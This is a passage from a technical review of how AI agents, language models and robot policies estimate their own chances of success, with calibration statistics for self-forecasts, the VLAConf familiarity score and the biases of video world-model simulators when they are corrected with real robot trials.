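| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Within tasks, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |

The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. It did not get detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, though only 7 to 13 tasks allowed that comparison before and after training. On TextWorld, a set of text games, however, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three steps.

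Hathidara attributes much of the fall in ECE to the agent learning the base rate. Average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent succeeded in about 20% of attempts, but failed attempts last longer and so contribute more steps. A constant confidence of 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the best version's score was only 0.01 better. Over the first three steps, the trained versions scored between 0.137 and 0.157, compared with 0.161 for a constant.

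The signal was still useful for choosing when to continue. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training.

### Forecasts before the first action

A model's forecast of its own success, made before acting, could help decide whether to start a task or hand it to a stronger model. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models for such forecasts on terminal tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. One was GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, and the other two had 9 billion each. The researchers averaged five estimates from each model per task, all given before the model attempted the task 32 times.

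| TBLite, 100 tasks | Success rate | Average forecast | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The average forecasts are calculated from the reported success rates and gaps. All three models did worse than a constant forecast equal to their own success rate. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

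Correcting the average forecast would help only a little. Subtracting the average gap between forecasts and outcomes from every forecast lowers the Brier score by the square of that gap. Qwen3.5-9B's score would fall from 0.40 to 0.26, still worse than its constant forecast scores, and GLM-5.2's would fall to 0.19, slightly better than its constant forecast. The small models' forecasts are thus wrong on average and also of little use for predicting which tasks the models will solve. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

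### VLAConf and familiarity in robots

Many robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of these models produce continuous movements without token probabilities, so in *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate confidence from hidden states by measuring how similar the robot's situation is to those in successful demonstrations.

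The measure relies on random coin flips. Every moment in the demonstrations gets its own random list of 64 values, each +1 or −1, and a small network learns to predict the list from the model's hidden state. If a state occurs once, the network can learn its list exactly, and the average squared value of the prediction is 1. If the state occurs n times with n different lists, the best prediction is their average, and its expected squared value is 1/n. A state that occurs four times gets about 0.25. High scores therefore mark unfamiliar states. The full method has four stages:

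1. Combine the hidden states with readings such as the gripper's opening, and leave the robot's own model unchanged.
2. Compute the score, with the step number as a further input. An open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after it.
3. Take the mean or maximum score over the run so far.
4. Convert it into a probability by Platt scaling on runs with known outcomes.

Only the last stage uses outcomes, which it needs because demonstrations that all succeed cannot show how often unfamiliar situations end in failure. In simulated tests with the model π0.5, Huang and colleagues used 50 labelled runs for each of three groups of tasks and tested on 450 more. The model succeeded about 91% of the time.

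| Halfway through a run | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant again had the lowest ECE. VLAConf ranked failures much better than a regression fitted to the same 50 outcomes, probably because it had already learned from the demonstrations which situations were normal.

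The AUROC of 0.876 may be too favourable. In successful runs, "halfway" meant half the time to the first success, which nobody knows during the run. If failed runs lasted until the time limit, their halfway point came later, so their maximum was taken over more steps and would tend to be higher. This is the step-counter problem again. Before the robot moved, VLAConf's Brier score was 0.082, about what a constant forecast of 91% would get.

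On a real robot arm, the method forecast success for 151 runs of three tasks. Its Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always forecasting each task's overall success rate would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. The paper calls the signal informative on the real robot, but these figures do not support that. The method did better in simulated tasks with changed objects, lighting or camera positions. However, the researchers refitted the Platt map for each group of tests, so the results do not show whether a map fitted under one set of conditions would give correct probabilities under another.

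### What a world model adds

A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. For robots, it is usually a video model that takes a camera image and a planned movement and generates the next frames. The robot's *policy*, the model that chooses its actions, uses those frames to choose the next movement. After the simulated run ends, a person or another model judges whether the task succeeded.

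If K of N simulated runs from the current situation succeed, K/N estimates P(Y = 1 | hₜ) directly. Each run already includes recovery from errors and causes that affect several steps, so we don't need to multiply step confidences. K/N also provides evidence beyond the policy's own confidence, because the simulator has learned from recordings of what actions did and can show a cup falling over even if the policy is confident.

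But the estimate reflects the success rate in the simulator, which can differ from the true rate. If the true success rate is 55% and the simulated one is 70%, more runs will bring the estimate closer to 70%.

### Where simulated success goes wrong

Small errors compound because each generated frame is the starting point for the next. If a simulation has a 2% chance of going wrong at each of ten steps, about 82% of runs stay accurate throughout. The policy can add to the error by responding to a false image with movements it would not make in reality. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, shows a generated video in which a new object appears beside the gripper. Its simulated runs last eight seconds, and it lists consistent runs of a minute or more as an unsolved problem.

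Some evaluations limit this error by replaying recorded actions instead of letting the policy react to generated frames. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) does this for six policies on 90 matched sessions each. Replay can show whether a simulator reproduces known runs, but it can't forecast a new run of a policy that reacts to its observations, because the actions for that run don't exist yet.

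Many world models also turn failures into successes, perhaps because their training videos mostly show successful runs. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline simulators showed completed tasks after grasps that had failed. *ProWorld* (2026) compares simulated and real success rates for 12 pairs of policy and task, and fits a straight line to them:

simulated rate = 0.82 × real rate + 10.5 points.

A policy that really succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 27% of the time. Without failed runs in the training data, the fitted line for the apparent success rate was 0.76 × real rate + 18.4 percentage points, so the same policy would appear to succeed 34% of the time.

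Like the language-model judges described earlier, the success detector makes its own errors. A detector that accepted 92.5% of successful videos and 10.5% of failed ones would produce *ProWorld*'s first line exactly, even if every video were accurate. We therefore can't tell from the line whether the errors come from the video model or the detector. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that both need to be checked against real outcomes.

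These checks are often small. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes one with 24 successful and 24 failed real episodes. Even if a detector rejected all 24 failures, the 95% upper bound on its false acceptance rate would be 12%. Generated videos may also contain flaws that real footage lacks. Text agents are hard to judge too. In the study by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 chose the most promising of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task. It picked a successful attempt on 65% of tasks, although 85% had at least one.

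A simulator's success estimates can also become too high when it is used to choose or train a policy. Suppose that ten plans each have a 60% chance of success and the simulator's errors vary between plans with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The plan with the highest simulated success rate will score about 75% on average, but its real chance is still 60%. Training a policy inside the simulator can inflate the estimate more, because training searches many more actions and the policy can learn movements that succeed only through a flaw in the simulation. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), choosing the best of several candidate actions by their predicted value gave no statistically established gain in task success. A simulator's results may match real results for policies trained only on real demonstrations, like those in the Veo study, but not for policies trained inside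 the simulator.

### Ranking policies and predicting their success rates

Researchers usually judge a simulator by how well its success rates correlate with real ones. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses this correlation as its main measure. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the rates, and Pearson's measures how closely the paired rates fit a straight line, whatever its slope and height. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality and 50%, 60% and 70% in simulation, both correlations are 1, but the simulated rates are too high by an average of 20 percentage points.

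| World model | Comparison | Order | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProWorld | 12 policy–task pairs | Spearman 0.94 | 7 points too high at a real rate of 20%, 4 too low at 80% |
| DreamTrue | 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty | Spearman 0.94 | Average gap of 7.1 points |
| Veo | 8 policies, 80 scenes and instructions | Accurate ranking | Too low |

The ProWorld gaps come from the fitted line, so they leave out the scatter around it. DreamTrue used a physics simulator as its reference rather than a real robot, and averaged only ten runs per combination. Its errors nearly cancelled, leaving an overall bias of 0.4 points, so its average estimate was much more accurate than its individual estimates.

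The errors go in both directions. Veo's predictions were too low, both in familiar scenes and with new objects or backgrounds. *Physical AI* reports that Ctrl-World, another video model, also underestimates success because of errors in contact and motion. Both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy.

High correlations can also be based on few policies or noisy real-world success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.983, but across only six policies. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877, with 20 real runs per policy. At a success rate of 50%, 20 runs give a margin of error of 22 percentage points, so some of the disagreement between simulated and real success rates may come from the real measurements. When researchers pool several tasks, part of the correlation may only reflect that success rates in the simulator are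 higher for easy tasks than for hard ones.

### How many real runs correct the gap

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) combined 60 real trials with hundreds of simulated ones in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their method repeats each real trial in simulation and uses the average difference between the paired real and simulated scores to correct the average of all the simulated scores, as in the prediction-powered inference described earlier. They used a conventional physics simulator, but the method also works with a learned one.

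A robot arm had to pick up and place about 120 different objects, with partial credit for a good grasp. For one policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Running 700 additional simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.160. Without them, the same reduction would have taken at least 15 more real trials, an increase of over 25%. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped.

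Sixty real trials therefore removed the bias but left an interval 16 points wide. Further simulation could not narrow it much, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired differences. If real and simulated outcomes disagree in a share d of pairs and the simulator is too high by b on average, the variance of one difference is d − b². With d = 0.20 and b = 0.10, this is 0.19:

| Margin of error for the success rate | Real runs paired with unlimited simulation | Real runs alone, 60% success |
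|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 73 | 92 |
| 5 points | 292 | 369 |

The saving of about 21% is close to what Badithela and colleagues found, and they name video world models as a next step for such paired tests. At d = 0.30, the variance would be 0.29, and adding the simulator in this way would be worse than ignoring it.

### Setting the level for a new task

Reusing a correction on a new task saves real runs only if the simulator's error stays the same. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which compares a conventional simulation with a real robot arm, every policy did better in simulation, but the gap ranged from 9 to 31 points. One policy put an object into a bin in all nine simulated runs but in only three of nine real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot could easily knock it out of place. A correction learned on tasks without the bin would not have accounted for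 this.

The accuracy of learned simulators can also vary between tasks. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six world models on two real-robot tasks, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, and concluded that accuracy does not carry over uniformly between them. Ctrl-World's error in predicting the stage at which runs failed was 0.83 for sweeping and 0.40 for clothes, but its error in predicting the type of failure was slightly smaller for sweeping.

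*ProWorld*'s fitted line could be used to correct new estimates. Inverting it turns a simulated rate of 30% into an estimated real rate of (30 − 10.5)/0.82 = 24%. But the line was fitted to the same 12 pairs it describes, so its fit doesn't show whether it works for new tasks. One could test this by leaving out all the results for one task, fitting the line to the rest, predicting the missing real rates, and repeating this for every task.

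The spread of the errors in that test shows how much weight to give a simulated estimate on a new task. If the errors in the corrected estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, an estimate of 60% corresponds to a beta prior with a + b = 0.24/0.01 − 1 = 23, so it carries as much weight as about 23 real runs. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it carries as much weight as only five. In both cases, a few real runs on the new task are still necessary, because the simulated estimate cannot reveal a change like the lighter bin.
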